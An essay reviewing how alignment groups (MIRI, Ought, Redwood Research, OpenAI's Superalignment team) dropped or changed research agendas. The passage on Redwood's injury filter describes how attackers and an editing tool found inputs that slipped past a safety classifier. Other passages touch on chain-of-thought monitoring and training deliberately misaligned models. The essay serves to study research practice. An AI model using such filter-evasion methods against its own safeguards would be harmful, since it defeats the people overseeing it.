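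It is much harder to judge whether the failure counts against the idea. Outsiders know that MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, but not what the alternative was, which experiments the team ran, or where it got stuck, so they cannot tell whether an idea of their own is the one MIRI tried. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI attempted or how it turned out.

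A reviewer of alignment charities pointed out in 2019 that a group might publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing. One reader replied that MIRI's caution was not just a cover, since it had once spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, which was a real result. The announcement a year later suggests that the reviewer was at least partly right about the lack of results. But MIRI had adopted its secrecy policy in 2018, when its researchers were excited about the work, so the original purpose can't have been to hide a failure.

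The case for secrecy weakened once the programme failed. If the theory was wrong, describing it would probably do little harm and could save other people years of work. If the theory was right and MIRI had only carried out the research badly, publication might still be dangerous, which would give MIRI a reason to stay silent. Its silence is therefore slight evidence that it did not consider the theory refuted, but it could just as easily mean that nobody wanted to spend months writing up a failed project. By at least one account, MIRI's rules seem not to have been the main obstacle. A commenter on *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* thought that a programme should be made public, without much bureaucracy, if all of its researchers considered this obviously right.

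Even full publication might not have shown whether the theory was flawed or the attempt was poor. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports that the funder had found it difficult to evaluate the technical quality of MIRI's research in 2016, when MIRI still published most of it. But even a short list of the approaches the team tried, and where each one failed, would have helped others to judge.

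Without such a list, people guessed, and some applied the verdict to work that MIRI had never said it covered. A researcher whom MIRI used to support later wrote that when MIRI seemed to declare defeat, many people concluded that any mathematical approach to understanding agents was doomed. The researcher blamed MIRI's disappointing record partly on poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research, but had not felt comfortable saying so while on its payroll. Most of the mathematical work on agents was public, so people who doubted it could have read it.

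## Ought: from experiments on divided reasoning to a product

Unlike MIRI, which kept its experiments private, Ought published its own in detail, but they settled very little. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the small non-profit to find ways for machine learning to help people think. In 2018 and 2019 it ran experiments on an idea called factored cognition. By late 2020 it was building Elicit, a research assistant, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. Ought maintained that Elicit tested the same idea as the experiments, while critics thought a product had replaced alignment research.

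### How to split a question, and what gets lost

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones that people or models can answer without seeing the whole. One of Ought's practice questions was how many cells there are in a certain tiny frog. One helper can estimate the frog's volume, another the volume of a cell, and a third can divide the first by the second. If the estimates are 100 cubic millimetres and 1,000 cubic micrometres, the frog has about 100 million cells.

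Now suppose the second helper sees only "What is the volume of a frog cell?" A frog's unfertilised egg is a single cell that can be a millimetre across, so the helper could correctly answer "about half a cubic millimetre." But that answer leads to an estimate of 200 cells for the whole frog. Someone working alone would see at once that this is absurd, but the third helper, who sees only two numbers, may not. Asking for "a typical body cell" would fix the problem, but whoever writes the question has to foresee the misunderstanding, and longer questions take longer to write and read.

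Divided reasoning matters for alignment because Paul Christiano's plan, called amplification, depends on it. Examples of what a person does in ten minutes are much easier to collect than examples of what a person does in ten years, so developers could train a model to imitate ten minutes of careful work. Many copies of the model would then work together on harder problems, a new model would learn to imitate the whole group, and the process would repeat. If most hard questions can be split, such a system could become very capable while every step stayed small enough for a person to check. If they can't, developers will get better results by training models on final outcomes, and will probably do that. Debate also relies on splitting up arguments.

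### The first experiments

Models in 2018 could not reason well enough to test this, so Ought used people. Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups solved only a few in the time available. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

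In a second project, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people, and one wrong line of code remained until the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

This sounds worse than it is, because most problems got little more time than one person working alone might have used. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that little could be concluded, since the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

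### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work of answering a question to splitting the work of judging an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an enormous tree of subquestions. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a different judge with the same limits then had to decide which expert's reply was honest. The resulting trees of questions also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a decision.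 Ought acknowledged in October that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought then tried a much smaller experiment. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes 51 arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

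| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Only the last row tests factored cognition, because it is the only one where judges worked on separate parts of an argument. Accuracy in that row was better than guessing, but Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, picking those that worked best at each level. With two other settings, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. The gap between 65% and 69% means almost nothing with about 50 claims, and some judges in the last row had also seen slightly more text.

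Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem for a method that rejects a claim if any step fails. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a sound five-step argument passes 59% of the time, and a sound 50-step argument about 0.5% of the time. Ought tried to reduce such errors by combining several judgements of each step, but the results then depended heavily on how it combined them.

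Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit the claim, but he or she meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from the rest of the review, which mentioned, for instance, that one was a college graduate, but not from any short quotation.

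Ought concluded that the method could be used to distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle even for arguments with a few steps. It expected larger trees, better instructions and more varied evidence to help. It wanted to show that accuracy improves as arguments get deeper, which would have been a real test of the idea, but two levels were too few to determine whether it does.

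None of these experiments produced a negative result in the strict sense, meaning failure on a test that a promising idea would probably have passed. They showed that splitting up work is slow and that inexperienced people do it badly, but not whether practised people or models could do it well. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, said the results were not "very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Ought's *Updates* list no further experiment with people.

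### Why Ought built Elicit

Ought's staff explained the move most fully in August 2022, when they answered questions on a forum. In the early experiments, choosing the right task had seemed about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the mechanism was bad or they should have picked a simpler task. Their findings also seemed unlikely to hold in real use. People who use a product bring their own tasks and care whether the reasoning is good, so the team got better feedback. The staff also said they liked building things.

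The explanation about tasks is believable because Ought's earlier reports describe the same problem. In January 2020, for example, it suspected that judges had not understood what it wanted, and proposed starting again with arguments about arithmetic. Ought also had a product in mind before it had any results to be disappointed by. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, it already expected to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on how the research went.

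Ought had enough money to pay for more experiments. In February 2020, a month after the film-review report, it announced $3.8 million in donations, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano (Ought, 2020). It said the donors recognised it as an "unusual research-product hybrid organization".

The release of GPT-3, the first language model that could do many of the subtasks reasonably well, probably doesn't explain why Ought moved from experiments to a product. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, from November 2020, dates the end of the experiments to late 2019, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-3 until 11 June 2020, according to an essay on Elicit by Byun and Stuhlmüller. The first version of Elicit was also a forecasting tool, and Ought was still adding GPT-3 features in December 2020, according to jungofthewon in *Beta test GPT-3 based research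 assistant*.

GPT-3 may still have affected whether the experiments resumed. In February 2020 Ought described its work as "mostly with human experts", so it had probably not yet ruled out more human experiments. By the end of the year a model could replace some of those people, which made another round less attractive. GPT-3 also affected what Elicit became. Ought came to think that forecasters mainly lacked good research, and it turned Elicit into a tool for finding and summarising scientific papers.

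Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023 for different reasons. Ought (2023) said that its board had sold the intellectual property so that Elicit could raise money and grow, and that the stake Ought received was a good financial deal in itself. Elicit raised $9 million and took on most of the staff. Christiano sat on the board that approved the sale, as did Owain Evans, who had worked on the experiments. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

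### The critics and Ought's reply

In late 2021, a forum participant asked why Ought's work still counted as alignment. The participant wrote that Ought had won support for testing Christiano's ideas and had since moved to a product that seemed "really cool" but not very related to alignment. An Ought co-founder answered that the product, Elicit, was a bet on the same approach. To answer a scientific question, Elicit would suggest subquestions, find papers on each, take an answer from each abstract and combine the answers. The co-founder called this the natural continuation of the human experiments, now that models could do the work.

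John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He argued that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows it. A business owner and a lawyer, for instance, will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. A participant in the relay had told him that people spent their time catching up on the notes until somebody ignored them and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought Ought deserved credit for running the test but should have accepted the result.

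The relay is weak support for this. One supporter of factored cognition predicted before it began that a hard puzzle would be nearly impossible with a ten-minute limit, because explaining things to other people is difficult. If believers and sceptics both expect an experiment to fail, its failure should hardly change anyone's mind. Wentworth's examples from working life are better evidence, because there are many of them and companies have had strong reasons to find a solution.

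The same supporter replied that identical models, unlike a company's employees, would have no rival ambitions, and that designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but doubted that office politics was the main problem with bureaucracies. He argued that well-meaning people also pass on whatever sounds persuasive, and that in a very large tree the most persuasive errors could spread furthest. Nobody in this exchange had an experiment that could settle the disagreement. Ought's chief operating officer, jungofthewon, thought people could endlessly trade real-world examples for and against dividing up reasoning, and preferred to discuss how the field should update on research results.

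Ought's claim that Elicit tested the idea is only partly convincing. Elicit did split up research questions, and its staff said they wanted to learn where splitting was useful and could compete with other methods. But a test would have to compare a system that splits questions with a similar one that doesn't, and Elicit's popularity was no substitute for that comparison. Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users in 2023, and these users presumably cared whether it found the right papers, not how it found them. In 2022, thirteen months before Elicit became a for-profit company, its staff acknowledged that the most useful feature might teach them nothing about alignment and that a bigger model was sometimes the best fix for a product problem. They also wrote that a for-profit company would find it harder to make such choices well.

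### Supervising the steps

Ought's clearest contribution after 2020 was its April 2022 argument for the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". Ought argued that a model trained only on results may learn to produce results that look good, and that people can't check the results of a long-term forecast or policy in time. It proposed building systems from steps that people can understand and check directly. For example, to find out whether a medical study was double-blind, a system could check whether each paragraph mentions a placebo and show the sentence that supports its answer.

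Larger laboratories soon began working on something similar. In 2022 DeepMind researchers compared feedback on each step of a maths solution with feedback on the final answer, and OpenAI published a larger comparison in 2023. Both found advantages in checking the steps. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, relies on the same hope that the steps will reveal problems even when the answer looks good.

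However, these methods don't require any person or model to work without the context, which was the part of factored cognition that Ought had found so difficult. The model that writes the fifth step of a solution has read the first four, and so has whoever checks it. The later successes therefore support supervising reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether people or models can divide a problem among helpers who can't see the whole.

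A better opportunity is the explanation that best fits Ought's decision. The experiments had been slow and hard to interpret, which made a product look more attractive, but Ought had planned to move towards applications since 2018 and had the money to continue either way. Even if the judges had been right 95% of the time, it would probably have run a few more studies and then built something like Elicit. The experiments could not have shown the idea to be wrong, so "failure" is too strong a word for them, and the move was not self-correction. Absorption describes what happened to one half of the idea, the checking of steps. The other half still lacks a fair test, though one would now be much cheaper, because current models could play every role in the film-review experiment and work through far deeper arguments than Ought's volunteers could.

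## Redwood Research: two agendas dropped between 2021 and 2023

Ought's staff could not tell whether their experiments had failed because of the mechanism or because of the tasks they had picked. Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in Berkeley in 2021, had a similar problem with two agendas. In one, it tried to build a system that would almost never make a certain kind of mistake, and in the other, to explain what happens inside language models. By spring 2023 it had largely stopped the first and was winding down the second. It had meanwhile lost a $6.6 million grant when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, so lack of money is an obvious alternative to the reasons its leaders gave.

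### A filter for injuries

In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs on which a model fails badly, train the model on them, and repeat. Redwood was interested in AI systems that might one day hold positions where a single mistake is catastrophic, so good average behaviour is not enough. It practised on a much more harmless problem, in which a system was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth where nobody got hurt. People can usually recognise an injury but can't write down an exact rule for one. Redwood hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed.

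Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used one language model to write the continuations and another, the classifier, to estimate how likely each was to contain an injury. They discarded any continuation that scored too high. The classifier first learned from 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. The team then attacked it in three ways, retraining it on the new examples each time:

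1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

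After this training, the average time contractors needed to find an injury that the classifier missed rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. A random test set of about 100,000 examples contained 2,447 injuries, and the classifier missed two of them before the training and two after it. At that rate, about 20 injuries would get through per million continuations generated. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a modest improvement. The failure rate was low because Ziegler and colleagues used a very cautious cut-off, rejecting any continuation that scored above about 0.2%. This threw out roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations but hardly affected the quality of what remained.

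### How Redwood changed its account

Redwood's optimistic first announcement presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of a model deceiving its developers. It estimated that the tool found failures about 1,000 times more cheaply than labelling random examples would. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When the team tested this, the tool cut the time contractors needed to find a failure only from 20 minutes to 13. Another reader, who had hoped the project would make attacks many orders of magnitude harder, asked whether it had worked. This reader welcomed a doubling in difficulty but thought it was probably the easiest doubling to get.

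In September 2022, the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its target and that the first post had been "too positive". Redwood added a notice to that post.

The follow-up contained an apology and new evidence. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, had taken about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. With the cut-off at 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set, although people had labelled most such rewrites as describing injuries.

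dmz still did not call this a negative result, because poor choices by the team could explain it. Contractors had mostly supplied borderline injuries, so the classifier got little practice on blatant ones. The team had updated the model only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. And the classifier could fail through plain ignorance. A commenter gave the example of a sentence saying that somebody's mitochondria "were liberated", which describes an injury only to a reader who knows some biology. Redwood was worried about capable systems that do harm knowingly, and a small model that misses the point of a sentence is a poor stand-in for one.

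Redwood was asked why the project was over if the team knew what to fix. It answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that it could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check. So as of September 2022, Redwood had dropped the injury task but not adversarial training. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised on the simpler tasks, said Redwood gave those up too, after making less progress than it wanted over several months.

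One cause of the early optimism had little to do with the results. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a 2026 conversation with Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris said that Redwood had been competing with Anthropic for staff and had felt pressure to look strong and competent, which he regretted. Redwood was still under that pressure when it made its correction in September, which makes the correction more credible.

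### Causal scrubbing

In late 2021, when its leaders still thought the injury project was going well, Redwood moved part of its staff to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field had no standard way to check whether an explanation was right. They might remove a part of the model they thought was important and see whether the model got worse, but this didn't show how much they had missed.

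*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test. It starts from an explanation of which parts of a model matter for some behaviour and what each one represents. If a part doesn't matter, researchers should be able to replace its activations with those from a random other input without hurting performance. If a part represents only whether the first number in a list is above 3, they should be able to replace its activations on a list that starts with 5 with those from a list that starts with 8. They make all the swaps that the explanation permits at once and measure how much of the model's performance remains. A large drop means that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

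Redwood's own explanations did not do very well. Its full explanation of a small model that decides whether brackets are balanced preserved 72% of the model's performance. Less detailed versions preserved 84% or 88% because they made fewer claims and so allowed fewer swaps. The team also tested a well-known account of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Ada" again, induction heads help to predict "Lovelace". In a two-layer model, the simple account preserved only 35% of performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team added to the account several more routes by which information could flow.

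When the team published these numbers, it presented them as evidence that the method was useful and expected to rely on it in future interpretability work. Shlegeris interpreted them differently in a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*. He called the negative results about interpretability its core contribution and wrote that they had led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. He was glad Redwood had left and wished it had never worked on interpretability.

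Ryan Greenblatt's research, most of which Redwood never published, supported the same conclusion. He tried to find out how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because it accounts for a fairly large share of a model's errors, whereas researchers often choose behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found many small rules that adjust one another, and the simplest way he found to reproduce their combined effect was to train another model.

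The decision took shape around December 2022. During a week's break in Redwood's interpretability training programme, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the work made sense. He and Greenblatt also remember going through the possible uses of interpretability and finding, for nearly every one, an easier approach that did not need explanations people could understand. They had come to feel that published papers overstated how well researchers understood models.

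### How good an explanation has to be

Whether 72% or 86% is a bad score depends on what the explanation is for. ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a year after Redwood changed its mind. Greenblatt thought an explanation of a whole language model would need to account for about 99% of its performance.

His reason was that crude models already achieve most of the reduction in loss that better models do. Suppose, for illustration, that a method that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7.0, an older language model has 2.1 and a newer one has 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's advantage over the word-frequency method has a loss of 7.0 − 0.98 × 5.0, or 2.1. This is no better than the older model's loss, so the explanation may have left out everything that makes the newer model more capable, and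 potentially more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found this point compelling, but replied that the safety-relevant difference between two models probably lies in a few places where one gets the answer right and the other doesn't, and that researchers might explain those places without explaining 99% of everything. He also suspected that the swaps themselves disturb a model, so that some of the lost performance isn't evidence about the explanation. Shlegeris doubted that, and proposed a test he expected researchers to fail: take a task that only a large model does well, work out how the model does it, and use the explanation to bring a small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance.

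Redwood's results are good evidence that the explanations people had in 2022 were far from complete, even for tiny models, but weaker evidence about methods nobody had yet tried. The scores are also hard to interpret, since one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote a few months later that they were "pretty confused" about what its numbers meant. Nor do the results show that looking inside models is useless for narrower purposes. Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would beat simpler methods, two years before Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because they did worse in that kind of comparison.

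Causal scrubbing had less influence on other researchers than on Redwood. Shlegeris thought this was partly because it is annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad. A few other researchers used it on small models, and Geiger and his colleagues (2025) brought it and many other methods under one mathematical theory.

### Whether FTX forced the decisions

The fullest public account of Redwood's finances comes from anonymous critics, who posted it in March 2023 after showing Redwood a draft. They counted just over $21 million in funding, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the FTX exchange's profits, had also granted $6.6 million, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and Redwood never received the money. Thomas pointed out that about a third of Redwood's funding went towards running Constellation, an office it shared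 with other groups. The lost grant was therefore about as large as the part of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant that paid for Redwood's own work.

| Date | Research | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Redwood starts the injury project | Open Philanthropy grants $10 million that year |
| Late 2021 | Part of the staff moves to interpretability | The team is growing |
| September 2022 | Redwood replaces the injury task with simpler ones | Open Philanthropy grants another $10 million in 2022 |
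| November 2022 | Both agendas continue | FTX collapses |
| December 2022 | Shlegeris turns against interpretability | Redwood is training 30 to 50 junior researchers |
| March 2023 | Adversarial training has largely stopped and interpretability is winding down | 10 researchers, down from a peak of 15; about ten people have left |

Redwood dropped the injury task two months before the collapse, so the collapse cannot explain that decision. It could have contributed to the two later ones, and the decision on interpretability came soon enough afterward to make a link plausible. But Redwood still had its main funder, already had the disappointing results, and went on to study model internals in other ways, so the change would not have saved much money. Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt cites a shortage of funds. The loss more likely affected how many people Redwood could employ than what they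 worked on.

Staff losses are also an unlikely cause. The critics did not date the departures, but they wrote that Redwood had let several people go after each change of direction because of that change, which would make the departures mostly a result of the decisions. Thomas gave a different explanation, that Redwood had grown too fast, against the advice of two people at Open Philanthropy, and could not manage everyone well. Poor management may have slowed both agendas. Still, Shlegeris and Greenblatt stayed, so interpretability did not end because it had lost its advocates. They also did not leave it for a better opportunity, because Redwood took up its next main agenda, AI control, only later in 2023.

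### A failed execution or a failed idea

The critics called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, and the best defence on one standard benchmark classified less than half of the altered pictures correctly. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could change anything they liked. The critics thought Redwood should have read more and consulted specialists first.

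Steinhardt disagreed with the critics, arguing that the problem was a good choice but Redwood had executed the project badly. He said that people can tell a convincing story about why any ambitious project was bound to fail, and that colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood was wrong to attempt two hard things at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. He said it should have started with the simplest case and noticed within a month or two that its methods were not working. The critics replied that they objected only to tackling the problem without a new idea, not to the problem itself, though they still considered it unusually hard.

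Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and talked to experts at the start, and had made other mistakes. He also thought earlier work on text was a better comparison than work on images. He had beaten one of Meta's text classifiers by hand in about ten minutes, but needed the rewriting tool to beat Redwood's.

As with MIRI's undisclosed programme, the difference matters to anyone who might try again. Redwood never ran the most direct test, which was to repeat the injury task with its three corrections. The simpler tasks were a partial test. They removed the contractors and the vague definition of injury, and progress was still slow, which counts somewhat against the idea. But Steinhardt blamed some of the delay on inexperience, including a few weeks the team lost to a problem specialists already knew about.

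Later evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to the method. Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, which stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. Shlegeris considers the two projects strikingly similar, and Greenblatt thinks Redwood should perhaps have built something of the kind in 2022 or 2023. Ethan Perez of Anthropic told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had not had much influence on the work, so Anthropic's success is fairly independent support for training filters against attacks, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach the near-perfect reliability Redwood wanted. Anthropic's problem was also easier in one respect, because a real attacker doesn't normally have a tool that suggests which word to change next.

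Redwood's leaders blame both the idea and themselves for the failure of their interpretability work. Greenblatt said they made many of their mistakes because they were not yet very good researchers and had poor instincts about when to give up on something. Shlegeris had chosen the field partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but it turned out to need other skills more. He now thinks they should have run many small, simple experiments or, better still, not worked on interpretability at all. He also said they had not been looking for a way to make it work, unlike Nanda, who tends to look for projects that will show something good.

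That last admission is more about the researchers than about interpretability, and someone with Nanda's temperament might have carried on after seeing the same 86%. But Redwood had built the test itself, ran it on its own explanations, and still expected to continue interpretability research when it published the scores. It probably would have continued if the scores had been close to 100%. Its decision to stop is therefore a fairly good example of self-correction, at least with respect to complete explanations. Its decision to drop adversarial training is a weaker example, because Redwood said at the time that it could not tell from its results whether the idea was bad or only the attempt.

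## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the reorganisations that followed

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended in May 2024, a little over ten months into the four years the company had given it. Both of its leaders left within days of each other, and nobody at OpenAI said publicly that the research had gone badly. Redwood's leaders, by contrast, stayed after dropping their two agendas and could point to results that had disappointed them.

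### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It did not expect RLHF to work on systems much smarter than the people judging them. It therefore wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the work of OpenAI's alignment staff. With enough computing power, OpenAI could then do far more of this research and use it to align increasingly capable systems.

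Such a researcher would have to be trustworthy itself. OpenAI planned to deal with this in three stages:

1. Train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging, and study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models, and confirm that the methods catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

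Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. It acknowledged that success was not guaranteed and said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers it had been solved. OpenAI did not say what result would make it stop the work early.

### Small models teaching large ones

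The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a supervisor can get good work out of a model more capable than itself. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a superhuman system, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, which included some mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

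They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small teacher model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If it copied the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, it would also get 60%, and the PGR would be 0.

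There was some reason to expect a PGR above 0. A large model has probably learned from its training text what it means for one sentence to contradict another, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

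Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, but students close in size to their teachers sometimes recovered more than 40%. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people will prefer. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

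Reward modelling is the task closest to real alignment training, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to look for better methods because it already expected this, so the result is a reason to pursue that work.

In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues came closer to testing the plan itself, which relied on aligning one system and using it to help align the next. They set up a chain in which each model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one. This clearly helped with chess, but in preliminary tests it helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with reward modelling. They concluded that the simple version would not be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors. These results count slightly against the plan, but a promising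 approach could easily have produced them at the first attempt.

Burns and colleagues also explained why their test may have been too easy. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but there may be no examples of superhuman work to train a superhuman system on. Such a system will also have been trained extensively to predict what people write, so it may copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

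OpenAI's public summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), called the results promising. Outside researchers also took up the subject. In May 2024, the month the team ended, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offered a mathematical explanation, in which a student model's gain over its teacher roughly equals the disagreement that remains between them after training. None of this suggests that researchers had lost confidence in the direction.

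### How each side described the end

After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for computing power, and had found it harder and harder to get its research done.

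Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike and answered that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward." In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

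Altman and Brockman may well have believed that, but their statement is weak evidence of why the team ended, because they wrote it afterwards, in reply to a critic, and did not mention any result. A preference for empirical work doesn't explain much either, since the weak-to-strong study consisted of experiments. The difference was that the team experimented on today's models to learn about future ones, while Altman and Brockman emphasised the models OpenAI was about to release.

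### The dispute over computing power

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got far less in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

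Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. OpenAI had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still kept its promise.

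The refused requests are better evidence than the missing 20%, because they show that the team wanted to do more work but managers would not give it the chips. According to one source, the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. But AI chips were scarce, and Kahn gives no figures for other teams. The refusals would support Leike's complaint about priorities if OpenAI mostly approved product teams' requests, but they would show a general shortage if it refused those teams just as often.

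The sources also disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Five sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after this. One said the team had been short of it from the beginning.

Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse, but they suggest somewhat different causes. If the team was always short of computing power, OpenAI had probably never given the work the priority it announced. The loss of Sutskever's influence was probably important if the shortage became much worse in November, since Kahn's sources said he was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Some news reports said he was still leading the team remotely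 in 2024, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after November. The team had therefore lost one of its two champions about six months before he formally left.

### Who could speak freely

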